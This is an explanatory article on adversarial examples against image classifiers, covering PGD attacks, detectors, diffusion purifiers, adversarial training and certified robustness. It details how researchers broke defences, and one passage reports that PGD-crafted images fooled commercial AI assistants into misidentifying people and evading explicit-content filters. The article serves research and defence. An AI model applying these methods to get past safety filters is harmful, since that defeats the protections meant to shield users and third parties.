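# Heuristic and Provable Defences Against Adversarial Examples, and When a Guarantee Is Needed

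## Adversarial examples and the two kinds of defence

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. The best-known cases are photographs. An attacker changes the pixels of a frog picture by amounts too small to see, and a model that had labelled the picture correctly now labels it as something else. Spammers also add innocent words to their emails to get past learned filters, and malware authors can pad their files for the same reason.

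The two kinds of defence differ in the evidence that they work. For a heuristic (or empirical) defence, the evidence is that the attacks tried against it so far have failed. Examples include detectors that flag manipulated inputs and adversarial training, which trains the model on adversarial examples. A provable (or certified) defence has a mathematical proof that covers every attack within a stated limit, including those not yet invented.

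The problem is older than modern neural networks. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, trace early cases to 1988 and to attacks on spam filters in 2004. In 2013 two groups independently found an effective general method for producing adversarial inputs. Biggio, Corona and colleagues (2017, first published in 2013), in *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time*, attacked programs that detect malicious PDF files. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, attacked image classifiers and coined the term "adversarial examples". They searched for the smallest change that would make a network give an image a label they had chosen, and found a barely visible one for every image they tried. Many of the altered images also fooled other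 networks, including some trained on entirely different images.

### Robustness, budgets and threat models

A classifier is a function f that takes an input x and returns one label from a fixed set. When the input is an image, x is a list of numbers. An image in CIFAR-10, a standard research dataset, has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, so x contains 3,072 numbers, usually scaled to between 0 and 1. A neural network computes a score for each label, and f(x) is the label with the highest score.

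The attacker adds a change δ to x, and a norm measures its size. Two norms dominate the literature. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any one coordinate, and the ℓ2 norm is ordinary straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. They can rank the same two changes in opposite orders. Moving all 3,072 numbers by 8/255 gives an ℓ∞ norm of about 0.03 and an ℓ2 norm of about 1.74, while turning a single number from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures. The perturbation budget, written ε, is the largest change the attacker may make. The model is robust at x if

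f(x + δ) = f(x) for every δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε.

Robustness is hard to establish mainly because the definition covers every permitted image. With 8-bit colour and an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, each of the 3,072 numbers in an image can take up to 17 values, so the number of permitted images has roughly 3,780 digits, and checking them one by one is impossible. The definition also leaves out the correct label. A program that answers "frog" to everything is perfectly robust but useless, so researchers report robustness together with accuracy.

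A budget is one part of a threat model, which states what the attacker knows, wants and is allowed to change. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) argues that a defence without a threat model makes no testable claim, since an attacker with no limits could replace the image or tamper with the model's weights. The attacker's goals matter too, because the maker of a malware detector, for example, may care only about malicious files that pass as harmless, not harmless files flagged as malicious.

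Researchers usually assume that the attacker has as much knowledge as possible. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the model's weights and its defence. An adaptive attack uses that knowledge to target the particular defence. Carlini and colleagues justify the assumption by a long-standing rule of cryptography, that a system should stay secure even when its workings are public. An experiment by Biggio and colleagues also supports it. They gave one simulated attacker full knowledge of the PDF detector and another only 100 sample files, labelled by the detector, from which to build an imitation of it. The second attacker succeeded only slightly less often.

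### Why small changes add up

A linear classifier shows where the vulnerability comes from. It multiplies each input number by a weight, adds up the products and a constant, and outputs "frog" if the resulting score is positive. A change δ therefore shifts the score by the sum of the products wᵢδᵢ. To lower the score as much as possible within an ℓ∞ budget of ε, an attacker moves every number by the full ε, down if its weight is positive and up if its weight is negative. The small effects then add up, lowering the score by ε × (|w₁| + |w₂| + …).

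Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, proposed that small changes to many inputs can add up to a large shift, because the total grows with the number of inputs while the limit on each change, ε, stays fixed. With 3,072 inputs, weights of size 0.01 and ε = 8/255, changing one input shifts the weighted sum by only about 0.0003. Changing all of them can shift it by 3,072 × 0.01 × 8/255 ≈ 0.96, although no pixel visibly changes.

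The attack works because the attacker chooses the direction of each change. If each number moved up or down by 8/255 at random, the contributions would mostly cancel, and the typical shift would be about 0.017, some 55 times smaller than when the changes are aligned. Szegedy and colleagues found a similar effect on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They added random noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, and a classifier still classified 51% of them correctly. Adversarial changes about one-sixteenth as large reduced accuracy to zero. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear model to tell 3s from 7s with 1.6% error, and an aligned change with a budget of 0.25 raised the error to 99%.

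For a linear model, the same arithmetic can prove either that an adversarial example exists or that none does. If an image scores 0.5, the attacker can push it to −0.46, so an adversarial example exists. If it scores 1.2, no change within the budget can bring it below 0.24. The second calculation is a certificate, which is a proof for one input that no change within the budget alters the prediction. The certified radius is the distance from the input within which such a proof holds, which for the second image is just under 10/255. There is no formula this simple for neural networks. The effect of changing one pixel depends on the values of all the others, so the change that looks best at the starting image may be a poor choice a short distance away. Attackers therefore have to search for adversarial examples, and defenders need more complex mathematics to produce certificates.

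### Projected gradient descent

The search uses the gradient of the loss. The loss is a number that measures the network's error on an example during training, and it is large when the network gives the correct label a low score. The gradient at an image is a list of slopes, one per input number, showing how fast the loss would rise if that number rose slightly. One backward pass through the network computes the whole list. Goodfellow and colleagues used it for a single-step attack that moves every input number by ε, up if its slope is positive and down if it is negative. On a linear model, this is the best possible attack.

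Projected gradient descent (PGD) replaces the single leap with many small steps, and became the standard attack after Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied it at length. With an ℓ∞ budget it runs as follows:

1. Start from the image, or from a random point within the budget around it.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current point.
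3. Move every number by a small step α in the direction that raises the loss.
4. Pull any number that has strayed more than ε from its original value back to the edge of the budget, and any number outside the range 0 to 1 back into that range.
5. Repeat from step 2, and at the end check whether the label has changed.

In symbols, xₜ₊₁ = Π(xₜ + α · sign(∇L(xₜ))), where L is the loss, ∇L is its gradient and Π pulls the result back as in step 4. In a tutorial, Locus Lab, a research group at Carnegie Mellon University, applies the attack to a network that classifies 95% of CIFAR-10 images correctly. With ε = 8/255, α = 2/255 and 20 repetitions, accuracy falls to 0%, and the altered frog looks almost identical to the original.

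PGD follows the gradient to increase the loss, so it can stop at a local maximum that is not the highest within the perturbation budget. A neural network's loss has many such maxima, and an adversarial example may lie at one that the search never reaches. Mądry and colleagues restarted the attack from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no extreme outliers. They conjectured that no attack relying on gradients alone would find much higher maxima, but acknowledged that isolated ones could exist.

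A search can also fail because it has no slope to follow. Biggio and colleagues ran into this with their attack on PDF malware detectors, a forerunner of PGD. A simple linear detector almost always missed a malicious file once the attacker had added five to ten well-chosen keywords. Neural networks looked far more robust because their scores were nearly flat around most malicious files. The gradient there was close to zero, so the search stopped almost where it began. When the researchers added a term that drew the search towards files resembling legitimate ones, it found the adversarial examples it had previously missed. Researchers now call this gradient masking, a property of a defence that makes gradients useless to an attack without removing the adversarial examples.

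### What attacks and proofs can establish

One successful attack disproves robustness at an input, because anyone can check the altered image. A failed attack doesn't prove robustness, because the search may have been too short, too weak or stuck. Further failures add less evidence if the attacks share a weakness, as all gradient-based attacks do against a flat score. Carlini and colleagues describe robustness as a "negative goal" because a defender has to show that no attack works, and experiments can only show that particular attacks failed.

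Random testing is even weaker. Carlini and colleagues consider a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A million trials would have less than a 0.1% chance of exposing the fault, but an attacker would search for it deliberately.

A certificate guarantees robustness only for one input, one model, one norm and one budget. It does not cover a slightly larger change or a rotated image. Some methods give certificates that hold only with high probability. *SoK*, a survey of the field (Li, Xie and Li, 2020), gives 99.9% as an example.

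With most methods, failing to prove an input safe is as inconclusive as failing to find an attack. Locus Lab illustrates this with a toy classifier of twelve points on a plane. Its method certified eight of them. Three of the other four were vulnerable, since the boundary between the two classes ran through the region open to the attacker. The fourth was visibly safe, but the method's approximation was too coarse to prove it.

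A sound verifier is a program that never labels a false property as proved, and anything that issues certificates has to be sound. A complete verifier will prove or refute every property if given enough time. Li and colleagues note that complete verification is NP-complete, which in practice means that the worst-case running time of every known method rises steeply as networks grow.

### Three accuracies

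Robustness at one input is weak evidence of a model's overall robustness, so researchers measure accuracy over a test set. Clean accuracy is the share of unaltered test inputs that the model classifies correctly. True robust accuracy, the quantity of interest, is the share at which the model is both correct and robust. Empirical robust accuracy is the share that it still classifies correctly under the attacks tried. Certified accuracy is the share that it classifies correctly and for which a verifier has found a certificate at the given budget.

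Their order follows from the definitions. An input with a valid certificate is robust, and a robust input survives every attack within the budget, including the ones somebody happened to run. Hence

certified accuracy ≤ true robust accuracy ≤ empirical robust accuracy.

True robust accuracy is usually infeasible to compute for large networks. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computes it for some small ones with a complete verifier, which shows how far it is from accuracy under attack and from certified accuracy. The table gives the paper's results for four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained for a different ℓ∞ budget. The certified figures come from an earlier, incomplete method.

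| Budget ε | Clean accuracy | Empirical (PGD) | True robust | Certified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 98.11% | 95.89% | 95.62% | 94.18% |
| 0.2 | 95.77% | 90.46% | 89.32% | 82.50% |
| 0.3 | 88.60% | 77.30% | 74.21% | 64.97% |
| 0.4 | 73.87% | 60.78% | 51.02% | 37.51% |

At the smallest budget, PGD is nearly exact, and the certificates from the older, incomplete method are only slightly less accurate. At 0.4, both are far from exact. PGD misses existing adversarial examples for 976 of the 10,000 test images (9.76%), and the incomplete method fails to certify a further 13.51% that are robust. From these two methods alone, one could conclude only that true robust accuracy lay between 38% and 61%.

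Recent papers still report results in these terms. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026) gives clean accuracy, certified accuracy and accuracy under AutoAttack, a widely used attack. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) treats accuracy under attack as an upper bound on the accuracy a complete verifier could certify.

The ordering holds only within one model at one budget, not between models. Suppose one network has an empirical robust accuracy of 60% and another has a certified accuracy of 40%. Better attacks can only lower the first figure, and better verifiers can only raise the second, so the two figures alone do not show which network is more robust.

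## Detecting or cleaning manipulated inputs

*On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (Fenaux, Srinivasa and Kerschbaum, 2026) divides heuristic defences into three groups: training a model to withstand attacks, detecting manipulated inputs, and purifying inputs before classification. Detection and purification leave the classifier unchanged, so engineers can add them to a model someone else trained. A detector rejects suspicious inputs. A face recognition system, for example, could pass a rejected photograph to a human. A purifier tries to remove the manipulation and sends the result to the classifier.

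Most detectors compute a score for each input and reject the input if the score crosses a threshold. The detection rate is the share of adversarial examples rejected, and the false-alarm rate is the share of clean inputs rejected. A stricter threshold raises both. Even with a false-alarm rate of 5%, a service that receives a million clean images a day rejects 50,000 of them. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Easily Detected*, Carlini and Wagner (2017) therefore recommend reporting the detection rate at a false-alarm rate of 1%.

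### Detector designs

The most direct approach is to train a second network to recognise attacks. Metzen, Genewein and colleagues (2017), in *On Detecting Adversarial Perturbations*, attached a small network to the middle of an image classifier. This detector takes in the classifier's activations, the numbers it computes between image and scores, and outputs the probability that the image is adversarial. To train it, they made an adversarial example from every training image, froze the classifier's weights and taught the detector to tell the two sets apart. The natural cut-off is a probability of one half, and raising it gives fewer false alarms but more missed attacks. On CIFAR-10 test images, half of them altered, the detector was right more than 80% of the time against every attack that cut the classifier's accuracy below 30%. It generalised well to attacks similar to or weaker than the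 one used in training, but less well to stronger ones.

Statistical detectors start from a description of normal inputs. Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, recorded a classifier's activations on its training images. They computed the average μ_c for each class c, and a covariance matrix Σ that describes how the activations vary together around those averages. For a new image with activations f(x), the detector computes the distance to the nearest class average,

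min over c of (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c).

This is the squared Mahalanobis distance, which gives more weight to deviations in directions where normal images vary little. The detector adds up weighted distances from several layers and rejects the image if the total is too large. Lee and colleagues set the threshold so that 95% of normal images passed. At that setting, the detector caught 95.8% of the adversarial examples that a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner produced on CIFAR-10, compared with 82.9% for the best earlier method.

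A third design compares predictions before and after simplifying the image. *Feature Squeezing* (Xu, Evans and Qi, 2017) runs the classifier on the original image and on several simplified copies. One copy has fewer colour levels, and in another a median filter replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. Rounding every pixel of a handwritten digit to black or white, for instance, erases a change of 0.3 to a pixel that was at 0. The idea is that simplification often changes the prediction for an adversarial example but hardly affects it for a clean image.

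The classifier outputs a list of probabilities for the original image and for each copy. The detector adds up the absolute differences between the original's list and each copy's list, which gives a number between 0 and 2 per copy, and takes the largest. It rejects the image if this number exceeds a threshold, which is set so that no more than 5% of clean training images are rejected. Setting the threshold requires no adversarial examples, so the defender doesn't have to guess the attack. The detector caught 98% of successful adversarial examples on MNIST and about 85% on CIFAR-10, averaged over roughly ten attacks. On CIFAR-10, however, it caught only 21% of the examples from Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack, one of the simplest known.

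### Carlini and Wagner's test of ten detectors

All these detection rates come from attackers who ignored the detector. Carlini and Wagner tested ten detection schemes from seven papers against three kinds of attacker. The first does not know that a detector exists. The second knows everything, including the detector's weights. The third knows the method but has to train an imitation of the detector on separate data. All three use the same basic attack, which looks for an altered image x′ that minimises

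‖x′ − x‖² + c · ℓ(x′),

where the norm is ℓ2 and ℓ falls as the classifier moves towards the label the attacker wants. The constant c balances a small change against a successful one. Because the attack has no fixed budget, the measure of a defence is how much farther from the original image the attacker has to go.

The table summarises the results for the first two attackers. Three of its rows mention principal components, which are the directions in which a dataset varies, ordered from most variation to least.

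| Detection scheme | Attacker unaware of it | Attacker optimising against it |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier retrained with an extra "adversarial" label | Caught 98.5% on MNIST | Always succeeded; mean distance 2.26, against 2.05 with no defence |
| Second network reading the image | Caught 98% on MNIST | Always succeeded; 2.31 against 2.05 |
| Second network reading activations (Metzen and colleagues) | Caught 81% on CIFAR-10, with 28% false alarms | Succeeded; 0.227 against 0.169 |
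| Principal components of the image | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded by changing only the leading components |
| Classifier limited to the leading principal components | Not reported | Easier to fool than an ordinary convolutional network |
| Principal components of activations | Caught 62% on MNIST, with 37% false alarms | Not needed |
| Statistical comparison of whole sets of images | Found no difference, even with 10,000 CIFAR-10 images | Not needed |
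| Density of normal activations around the input | Worked on MNIST only | Succeeded on MNIST; 3.81 against 2.05 |
| Disagreement between randomised runs of the network | Caught 75% on MNIST and 95% on CIFAR-10 | Succeeded 98% of the time; 3.68 against 2.05 on MNIST |
| Blurring the image | Undid 80% of attacks on MNIST | Succeeded at no extra distance |

Some schemes depended on quirks of the data. The principal-component test worked on MNIST because the border pixels of its digits are almost always zero and typical attacks changed them slightly. The colour photographs in CIFAR-10 have no such border, and the test found no difference between clean and altered images. The density test also failed on CIFAR-10, but because it rated 80% of the adversarial examples as more normal than the originals.

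To defeat a detector that is itself a network, Carlini and Wagner merged it with the classifier. Suppose the classifier gives scores to N labels, and the detector gives a score D(x) that is positive when it would reject the image. They defined a combined classifier with one extra label, "adversarial", whose score is

(D(x) + 1) × (the highest of the N ordinary scores).

If the highest ordinary score is positive, the extra label scores highest exactly when D(x) is positive. An image therefore fools both networks if the combined classifier gives it an ordinary but wrong label. The attacker can run the standard attack on this combined classifier because its gradient includes each pixel's effect on both networks.

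A linear example shows why the second condition hinders the attacker so little. Suppose the classifier's score and the detector's score are both weighted sums of the pixels. A change perpendicular to the detector's weight vector leaves the detector's score unchanged but can still lower the classifier's. Even if the two weight vectors are only 60 degrees apart, the best perpendicular change has 87% of the effect on the classifier's score of an unrestricted change of the same ℓ2 size. Unrelated directions in 3,072 dimensions are nearly perpendicular, so if the two weight vectors are unrelated, evading the detector barely weakens the attack.

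Metzen and colleagues had found in their own experiments that when an attack followed the gradients of both the classifier and the detector, the detector did little better than guessing and the classifier's accuracy fell below 30%. They then retrained the detector against this attack, which brought its accuracy back above 70%. That figure is for a single attack method that could change each colour value by at most 1/255.

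The scheme that held up best runs the network many times with randomly chosen neurons switched off, and rejects images on which the runs disagree. Carlini and Wagner's first combined attack on it failed, and the detector still caught 60% of the adversarial examples. They then searched for images that fooled many fixed random versions of the network at once, and succeeded 98% of the time. On CIFAR-10, the changes to the images had to be about five times larger than without the defence, but they were still invisible.

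Keeping the detector's weights secret did not help much either. Against the retrained classifier in the first row of the table, attackers who trained their own imitation succeeded 98% of the time, the same rate as with no defence, and needed changes only 4% larger. Fenaux and colleagues make a stronger case for secrecy. They ran nine attacks against 181 models and found that attackers did better when the model they practised on matched the target in being defended or undefended. A defender can therefore gain by hiding whether its model is defended. But secrecy about the model alone is weak protection. In *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples*, Zhang, Peetathawatchai and colleagues (2026) ran ordinary PGD on public image models and sent the resulting images to commercial assistants, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, without access to their weights. In tests of misidentifying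 people and evading filters for explicit content, success rates ranged from 22% to 100% across six models.

### Combining detectors

He, Wei and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Example Defenses*, tested whether several detectors are harder to evade than one. They combined three of the ten schemes (the two separate networks and the density test) and rejected an image if any of them flagged it. Fooling the classifier and all three detectors on CIFAR-10 took an average change of 0.18 in the ℓ2 norm, compared with 0.11 for the classifier alone, and both changes were invisible. The detectors often missed the same images, with more than 90% of the adversarial examples built to evade either network also evading the density test.

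He et al. also attacked feature squeezing, which combines several simplifications by design. They found adversarial examples for every MNIST and CIFAR-10 image they tried. On CIFAR-10, the altered images had a lower average suspicion score than the clean ones (0.168 against 0.225), so no threshold on that score could have separated them properly.

Xu and colleagues replied by testing the same attack on a different MNIST model with a much stricter threshold. It succeeded on 68% of images, often by making changes that people would notice. When they limited the change to any pixel to 0.3, it succeeded on 1%. Without that limit, randomising the rounding cut the success rate from 68% to 17%, but an attack that accounted for the randomness raised it to about 47%. These results show that the MNIST detector was less vulnerable than the original attack suggested. They are poor evidence of robustness,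 though, because the attack searches for small ℓ2 changes and was not designed to work within a limit on each pixel. Xu and colleagues also did not address the CIFAR-10 result.

### Tramèr's reduction

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that detection has only a limited advantage over correct classification. Many researchers had turned to detection because it seemed easier, since a detector only has to flag an input as manipulated, not find its correct label. The proof treats the classifier and its detector as one system that outputs either a label or a rejection. The system is robust at a clean input x with budget ε if it labels x correctly and, for every input within distance ε of x, either gives the correct label or rejects. Requiring it to label x correctly rules out a system that rejects everything.

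From any such system, Tramèr builds a classifier that never rejects. Given an input z, it works as follows:

1. Run the original system on z. If it gives a label, return that label.
2. If it rejects z, search all points within ε/2 of z for one that it accepts, and return the label of that point. If there is none, guess.

Suppose the original system is robust at x with budget ε, and an attacker moves x to some z at most ε/2 away. If the system accepts z, its label is correct, because z lies within ε of x. If it rejects z, the search is bound to find something, because x itself lies within ε/2 of z and the system accepts x. The search may find a different point z′ first, but by the triangle inequality

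d(x, z′) ≤ d(x, z) + d(z, z′) ≤ ε/2 + ε/2 = ε,

and the system labels every point it accepts within ε of x correctly. The new classifier therefore returns the correct label in every case. If a detector is robust at budget ε on 75% of inputs, the new classifier is robust at ε/2 on at least 75%. Coding theory has a close parallel, in which a code that can detect a given number of errors can correct half as many.

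The classifier is too slow to deploy because step 2 searches everywhere within ε/2 of an image for a point the detector accepts, which is intractable when the detector is a neural network. But the classifier uses the detector exactly as trained, with no extra data.

Conversely, one can turn a classifier that is robust at ε/2 into a slow detector that is robust at ε. The detector rejects an input z whenever the classifier gives a different label to some point within ε/2 of z. Suppose it accepts a z that lies within ε of a clean input x. The point halfway between them is within ε/2 of both. The classifier gives this point the same label as z, because the detector accepted z, and the correct label, because the classifier is robust at x, so the label of z is correct. However, the detector also rejects any clean image at which the classifier is not robust, so its clean accuracy falls to the classifier's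 robust accuracy.

If running time is no concern, detecting adversarial examples within a given budget is thus as hard as classifying them correctly within half that budget. Tramèr used this to check the claims of 14 published detectors. One reported 75% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ2 budget of 2.9, which implies a slow classifier with 75% at 1.45. The best classifier then known reached 30%. Lee and colleagues' results implied a classifier with at least 81% at an ℓ∞ budget of 10/255, where the best known figure was 59%. The claims for 12 of the 14 detectors implied a classifier far better than any that existed, and none of their papers mentioned this. The most extreme claim, on MNIST, involved a budget larger than the average distance from a digit to the nearest image of a different digit, so an attacker could simply replace one digit with another.

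These claims could still be true despite the theorem, because a slow classifier might achieve what fast ones cannot. Tramèr considers this unlikely, because the evidence suggests that robustness is limited more by the amount of training data than by computing power. For instance, adversarially trained networks can reach 100% robust accuracy on their CIFAR-10 training images and still do much worse on new ones. A simpler explanation for the claims is that most of the 14 papers tested only fixed attacks that were not designed to evade the detector. Later attacks broke several of the schemes.

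Certified defences are a useful comparison because weak attacks cannot inflate their figures. The best certified classifier Tramèr cites had 39% certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 at 4/255, and the best certified detector had 37% at 8/255. The detector therefore had nearly the same accuracy at twice the perturbation size, as the theorem predicts. However, the theorem only applies to distances that obey the triangle inequality, and the usual measure of an adversarial patch (a sticker-like block of altered pixels) does not.

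### Cleaning the input

Purification cleans inputs instead of rejecting them. The simplest purifiers are ordinary image filters, which can appear effective against attackers who ignore them. Xu and colleagues found that a small median filter raised a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy from 2% to 77%, averaged over eleven attacks, while lowering clean accuracy by about five and a half points. But an attacker can treat a filter as one more layer of the network, and He and colleagues later did so by including a filter of the same size in the model they attacked. They succeeded on every image, with an average change of 0.205, slightly less than the 0.214 they needed with no filter.

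More elaborate purifiers use generative models, which learn what natural images look like and can produce new ones. *DiffAttack* (2023) describes a series of these defences built on successive types of image generator, ending with diffusion models. A diffusion model learns to remove noise from images a little at a time, so it can turn pure noise into a realistic picture.

Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, used this ability in a defence called DiffPure. It first adds random noise to the input,

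noisy image = √α · input + √(1 − α) · noise,

where α lies between 0 and 1 and a smaller α means more noise. The diffusion model then removes the noise step by step, and an ordinary classifier labels the result. The noise should drown out the attacker's small, precise changes but leave the main shapes for the diffusion model to rebuild. With too little noise the manipulation survives, and with too much the frog may come back as something else.

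Nie and colleagues proved that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images steadily closer to that of clean ones. This supports the idea but is not a certificate, because it does not guarantee the prediction for any particular image. They also proved an upper bound on the distance between the purified image and the clean original. The bound is the size of the attacker's change plus terms that grow with the amount of noise, so it is smallest with no purification. The evidence for DiffPure was therefore experimental. Under AutoAttack, DiffPure's robust accuracy exceeded that of the best adversarially trained models by up to 5.4 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and up to 7.7 points on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. On types of attack that those models had not trained on, the gain reached 36 points.

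### Stronger attacks on diffusion purifiers

These figures depend on how well the attacker can compute gradients through the purifier. This is difficult because tracing a gradient back through many denoising steps takes a lot of memory, and the random noise changes the result on every run. Some researchers had therefore used an approximation called BPDA, which runs the real purifier forwards but replaces it with a simpler function, often one that returns its input unchanged, when computing the gradient. Nie and colleagues instead computed gradients through the whole purifier with the adjoint method, which saves memory by solving a second equation backwards rather than storing every step.

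Lee and Kim (2023), in *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification*, found that numerical errors in the adjoint method weakened the attack. They replaced the full denoising process with a similar one that had fewer steps, so they could compute gradients through it directly. They also averaged each gradient over 20 random runs and ran PGD for 200 steps. DiffPure's robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 fell from 74.4% with the adjoint method to 46.8%. AutoAttack, the usual benchmark, was weaker than PGD against this kind of defence, leaving accuracy at 63.6% even with the better gradients.

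The table gives Lee and Kim's results for DiffPure, two related purifiers called ADP and GDMP, and DISCO, which cleans images with a different kind of network.

| Defence | Robust accuracy under BPDA | Under attacks with direct gradients |
|---|---|---|
| ADP | 66.9% | 33.5% |
| DiffPure | 81.5% | 46.8% |
| GDMP | 75.6% | 24.1% |
| DISCO | 47.2% | 0.0% |

SODEF reduced the robust accuracy of the classifier it was meant to protect from 53.7% to 49.3% under the stronger attack. DiffPure's robust accuracy was at most 46.8%, but it helped more than SODEF did, since the classifier behind it had no robust training of its own.

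*Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) helps explain why BPDA was so misleading. Blurring and JPEG compression barely change a clean image, so treating them as if they did nothing gives roughly the right gradient. Diffusion purifiers substantially alter even clean images, so the same approximation points the attack in the wrong direction. The study also mapped how purifiers respond to small changes in the input and found that they rarely restore the original image. More often, they smooth the manipulation into a weaker, more regular change.

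Attackers can also choose changes that a purifier is unlikely to remove. In 2025 Kassis and colleagues introduced DiffBreak, an attack that spreads smooth, gradual changes across an image. It limits them by how similar the result looks to the original, with no fixed ℓ∞ or ℓ2 budget. A denoiser tends to keep such changes because they resemble the natural variation in photographs. *TARO* (2026) reports that DiffBreak reduced two standard diffusion purifiers, one of them a version of DiffPure, to 0.0% robust accuracy on CIFAR-10. The paper proposes a new purifier that was substantially more robust to the same attack. That test used only 64 images because each attack takes so much computation, and the new purifier has not yet had the kind of outside re-evaluation that lowered DiffPure's figures.

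## Training on adversarial examples

Adversarial training changes the classifier instead of adding a detector or purifier to it. At each training step, the developer attacks the current network and then trains it to label the altered images correctly. In *Catastrophic Overfitting is Weight Drift the Training Loss Cannot See*, Pan (2026) calls it the most reliable known defence against adversarial examples. The evidence for that is experimental, and the method provides no certificates.

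### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that make the average loss on labelled images small. Adversarial training looks for weights that make the average worst-case loss small:

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here L is the loss of a network with weights θ on the altered image x + δ, y is the correct label, and E is an average over images. Mądry and colleagues took this form from robust optimisation, a field that goes back to the statistician Abraham Wald. The inner maximisation is the attacker's problem, and the outer minimisation is the developer's. One training step works as follows:

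1. Draw a batch of labelled training images.
2. Hold the weights fixed and run PGD on each image. For CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues used seven steps of 2/255 from a random starting point, with a budget of 8/255.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images, using the original labels.
4. Compute the gradient of that loss with respect to the weights, and move the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it.

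The next batch needs new attacks, because the network has changed.

Step 4 treats δ as fixed, although the best attack changes whenever the weights do. By Danskin's theorem, if the loss is smooth and δ maximises it exactly, the gradient of the loss at that δ gives a direction that lowers the worst-case loss. Neither condition quite holds for neural networks, because they have kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima. In Mądry and colleagues' experiments, the loss on adversarial examples still fell steadily during training.

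The weak point is the inner search. PGD returns the highest loss it found, and the true maximum may be higher:

L(θ, x + δ_PGD, y) ≤ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y).

Adversarial training lowers the loss on the perturbed images that projected gradient descent (PGD) finds, which is at most the worst-case loss over all permitted perturbations. If the worst-case loss on an image were small enough, no permitted attack on that image could succeed. A small loss on the image PGD finds doesn't guarantee this, because PGD may have missed an adversarial example. Certified training avoids this problem by minimising an upper bound on the worst-case loss. Even an exact search for the worst perturbation would cover only the training images, not the images the network is given later.

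The resulting CIFAR-10 network classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% for the same design after ordinary training. Its accuracy was 56.1% under the single-step attack, 50.0% under seven-step PGD and 45.8% under 20-step PGD. Running the training attack for 20 steps instead of seven therefore exposed adversarial examples that the shorter version had missed.

Robustness also required a larger network, because a robust classifier has to keep a whole box of width 2ε around each image on the correct side of the boundary, not just the image itself. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some gave every image the same label.

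### Single-step training and its collapse

The repeated attack steps take up most of the computation, so an obvious way to reduce it is to train with Goodfellow and colleagues' single-step attack. Mądry and colleagues found that this gave no robustness against PGD at large perturbation budgets. *Fast is better than free* (2020) made single-step training work in some settings. It named the typical failure "catastrophic overfitting", in which accuracy under PGD suddenly drops to 0%. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports this accuracy as 0.00% after single-step training without early stopping, and 50.48% after training with ten-step PGD.

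The single-step attack is optimal only if the loss is close to linear within the budget. The network can therefore lower its training loss either by becoming robust or by curving the loss surface so that the single step goes in a useless direction. Pan observed the second by saving a network's weights every 100 batches. Between two consecutive saves, accuracy under ten-step PGD fell from 44% to 11%, while clean accuracy rose from 73% to 80%. The cosine between the directions of the single-step attack and PGD fell from 0.82 to 0.00, so from then on the network was in effect training on clean images.

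This is gradient masking produced by training itself, and it barely showed in the training loss. When Pan gradually moved the weights from a robust average of their recent values to the collapsed values, the loss varied by at most 7.5%, but the network lost about 70% to 77% of its robustness. A weak test can be just as misleading. Accuracy under three-step PGD rose to 86% after the collapse.

*Prior-Guided Adversarial Initialization for Fast Adversarial Training* (2022) found that starting the attack from a random point delayed the collapse from about the 20th pass through the training data to the 70th. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports that at a larger budget of 12/255, single-step training gave 0.00% accuracy under AutoAttack with or without the random start. The model trained without the random start still classified 80% of clean images correctly.

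To prevent collapse, Pan keeps a running average of the weights, which changes much more slowly than the weights themselves, and resets the network to it whenever accuracy on held-out images under ten-step PGD drops. Combined with a modified training loss, this prevented collapse in every run and reached 50.45% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10. The safeguard can only catch failures that ten-step PGD detects.

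### TRADES

An attacked classifier can be wrong in two ways. It may have misclassified the clean image already, which is natural error, or it may have been right until a change within the budget altered the label, which is boundary error. Robust error is the sum of the two. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy* (2019) used this split to design a training method called TRADES, whose loss has a term for each part:

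L(θ, x, y) + β · max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of KL(p(x), p(x + δ)).

Here p(x) is the network's list of label probabilities for x, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much two such lists differ and is zero if they are identical. The first term trains the network to label clean images correctly, and the second trains it to keep its predictions stable, whether or not they are correct. The developer chooses β, and a larger value makes predictions more stable but reduces accuracy on clean images.

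TRADES gives developers control over the trade-off, but it still relies on a search for the worst δ, so it provides no proof either. *THAT* (2021) identifies another weakness on datasets with many labels, where most of the KL term comes from labels that the network gives almost no probability and that matter little to the prediction.

### Robust overfitting and generated images

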